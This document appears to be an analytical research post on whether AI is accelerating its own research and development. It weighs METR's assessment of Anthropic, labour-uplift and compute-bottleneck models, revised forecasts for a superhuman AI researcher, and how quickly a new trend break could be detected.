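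METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so the estimate that AI is the main cause depends heavily on METR's judgment.

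The published scores help somewhat to distinguish a one-time jump from a change of slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress at the old rate before and after it. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out, because they continue along a steeper line. Those scores are reasonable evidence for a new slope, but they cover only a year, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

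Time horizons have not shown the same acceleration so far. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85). If capability grew twice as fast, the doubling time should therefore have halved, from about four months to about two. But the time horizon took a year to rise from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to GPT-6 Astra's reported 40 hours, which is about 4.1 months per doubling, or 3.4 months counting only to GPT-6 Astra's release in September.

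The two findings may still be compatible. GPT-6 Astra comes from a different company, and METR's Anthropic figures include unreleased models. A speed-up of 1.4, the figure for all developers, would shorten a four-month doubling time only to 2.9 months, well within the interval Kinniment and colleagues give for the present trend. But the horizons themselves do not support halving the doubling time on the basis of the Anthropic assessment.

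In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

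1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and lowers the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour times experimental compute. Making methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
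3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it for several months takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times as much in total.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, close to Cotra's answer. But the answer is very sensitive to the starting figure, because the calculation squares the rate at which methods improve. Suppose compute and better methods each contributed half of past progress. Doubling the pace of progress would then require methods to improve three times as fast, which takes nine times as much labour. A pace 1.3 times as fast, the low end of METR's range, would require methods to improve 1.6 times as fast, which takes only 2.6 times as much labour.

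A much lower estimate from earlier in the year is also some reason for caution. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, estimates that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Engineering is only part of research, so the uplift to all research labour was presumably smaller. An uplift of 10 by the autumn would mean that it grew more than sixfold in about half a year. Better models could explain that increase, but so could METR attributing too much of the acceleration to AI.

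A large uplift is not enough to keep the acceleration going. Each improvement in AI must produce enough extra research to bring the next one sooner. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits this loop into steps and considers what the assessment shows about each. He now thinks better AI adds much more research labour than he had believed, but he has changed his mind less about how far extra labour can make up for limited computing power.

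The doubled pace is evidence against the view that labour barely helps without more compute, but it does not test Davidson's preferred view, that compute will cap progress at several times today's pace. Some methods may also work only in very large training runs, in which case researchers could not discover them without more compute, however many agents they had. METR saw no significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several potential ones. Davidson concludes that the outcome is still uncertain.

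### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecast

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast within a week of METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI, or roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. That speed-up is five months ahead of the pace in the group's *AI 2027* scenario.

Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 and a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They call the METR assessment the largest single reason for the change.

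| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that employees report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

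The last method gives the earliest date and is the least convincing. The full model had given the speed-up a very low probability, so keeping only the matching runs discards nearly all of them and leaves those with the most extreme settings. This is reasonable if the model was right and the world happened to be an unusual case, but if the model was wrong, the remaining runs may match November's figure for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and could not reach strong conclusions. They also found that the date becomes later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

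The simple extrapolations avoid this problem, and most still give dates in 2027. Several rely on the same recent data from Anthropic, so they are not independent. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Limits on compute and money

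Time horizons have grown alongside the computing power that companies spend on research, and that spending can't keep multiplying forever. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what would happen if it slowed. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, and that compute limits those experiments more than labour does. Compute then drives both factors, and the model reduces to

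growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

The constant c comes from past data. If compute grows half as fast, the logarithm of the horizon also grows half as fast, so the horizon takes twice as long to double.

Part of this model can be tested. It predicts that, among AI systems built with the same algorithms, the horizon follows a straight line against training compute when both axes are logarithmic. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with the different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A slope shared by both families explained about 91% of the variation within them, though the trend levelled off somewhat for the largest systems.

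They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about the old rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that.

| Milestone | Delay from the compute slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-month 50% horizon | about 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month 80% horizon | 7 years |
| One-week 50% horizon | 2 years |
| One-week 50% horizon, if extra compute brings diminishing returns | 7 years |

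A slowdown in compute growth would delay the 50% horizon less than the 80% horizon, because more of the 80% horizon's doublings would come after the slowdown begins. Faster growth since 2025 has made a slowdown less important, because fewer doublings would be left when it begins. At 3.6 months per doubling, the 50% horizon reaches a work-month before 2028, so a slowdown starting in 2028 would not delay that milestone. If compute growth halved in January 2028, the 50% horizon would reach a work-year in February 2029 instead of July 2028, and the 80% horizon would reach it in July 2030 instead of April 2029.

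The forecast already looks too pessimistic, since agents have reportedly reached a one-week horizon in 2026. The model's main weakness is that it assumes AI labour can't drive progress, while METR thinks AI labour is driving progress at Anthropic. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, because halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. METR also found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration. This counts against a strict link between compute and horizon growth, but it doesn't refute the model, because spending on experiments could have grown faster.

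Money may not run short as soon as the projections suggest. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd (2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Much of the increase comes from Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep up that rate once it accounts for most of the total.

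### Gains that run out and experiments that take time

Some of the recent growth may have come from increasing reinforcement learning's share of training compute from a tiny starting point, which companies can do only once. If that share starts at 1%, a company can increase the compute it uses for reinforcement learning 100-fold before it equals the whole original training budget. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the budget does. If this explanation is right, the fast growth is temporary and will amount to a one-time jump.

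In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst makes a similar argument about methods that are expensive to scale but started from very low levels. *METR Time Horizons* uses the same idea to predict slower growth, which has not happened so far. Either reinforcement learning still has room to grow or something else has replaced it as the main source of progress.

Training on longer tasks may also be harder, because reinforcement learning needs many attempts and a score for each. A company can generate thousands of short programming problems that a computer can score in seconds, but it can't as easily produce thousands of month-long research projects with known outcomes. If agents need practice at roughly the length they are tested on, a shortage of such tasks could slow growth as horizons approach a work-month. So far, though, horizons have reached about 40 hours without an obvious slowdown, which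 suggests that skills learned on shorter tasks carry over quite well to longer ones.

Delays from experiments that take a fixed time are harder to avoid. Suppose a round of research takes ten weeks, six for planning, coding and analysis and four for a training run. Even if AI did the six weeks of work instantly, each round would still take four weeks, so research could go at most 2.5 times as fast. Companies can run smaller experiments, or more of them at once, but some questions require a large run. Under this kind of limit, research could speed up substantially and then stop accelerating, so a superexponential curve fitted to the early period would badly overestimate later progress.

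### What happened in 2024

The speed-up since 2024 could be a sudden break, part of a steady curve, or partly a result of METR's changes to its tasks. These explanations are hard to tell apart. For example, the horizon doubled every 7.3 months from GPT-2 to the first GPT-4, every 5.7 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and every 3.9 months from there to GPT-6 Astra's reported 40 hours.

A curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 5% less time than the last, and the present one takes 3.6 months, fits the measurements well. It gives 1.9 seconds for GPT-2, 3.7 minutes for GPT-4 and 75 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with measured horizons of 2 seconds, 3.5 minutes and 60 minutes. But a sudden speed-up in April 2024 fits about equally well. If the horizon doubles every seven months until then and every 4.1 months afterwards, the trend gives about 70 minutes for Claude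 3.7 Sonnet and also comes close to the other points.

The steady curve reaches a time horizon of one work-month in June 2027, and the broken line reaches it in August. They reach one work-year in May and October 2028, respectively. The disagreement about what happened in 2024 therefore shifts the work-month forecast by only about two months.

Changes to the tasks explain some of the speed-up. The four horizons come from three versions of METR's suite, and the switch to version 1.1 alone made the trend since 2023 steeper. But task changes can't easily explain all of it, because Ho and colleagues found a similar speed-up in data from 38 benchmarks. Their capability scores rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. However, their method fits two straight lines that meet, so a gradual speed-up would also appear as a break.

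The usual explanation for the timing of the 2024 acceleration is the arrival of reasoning models. Ho and colleagues note that every model to set a capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and that a forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low. The fitted break comes a few months too early to match this explanation, but its date is approximate. AI assistance with research is a less likely cause. Popst points out that capability growth sped up at least 18 months before coding agents were, in his view, good enough to help researchers. The acceleration is therefore poor evidence that AI was already speeding up its own development, even if it is doing so now.

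### How soon a new break would show

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method could detect a break by simulating benchmark scores in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled. When the noise was realistic and the speedup affected all models, the method detected it within two to three months. But it also gave false positives in 38% of simulations without an acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions.

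An alarm from such a method is weak evidence by itself. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace of progress has just doubled, and the method always detects a real doubling, an alarm raises that chance only to 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for closer study.

A break would take longer to show up in time horizons, because METR measures fewer models and each measurement is often off by a factor of two. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, the horizon would take 3.6 months to reach twice the old trend. At that pace, agents would reach a horizon of one work-month after 3.7 months, at about the same time as the first clear sign of the new slope. A doubling time that shrank by 10% with each doubling would be much harder to notice, because after a year the horizon would be only 1.4 times as long as on the old trend.

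Data from inside AI companies would give earlier warning of a change of pace, because the companies test their models before releasing them and know how much of their research AI is doing. METR's assessment used such data, but it covered only one company, and most of the evidence that would help outsiders watch for the next change is redacted.
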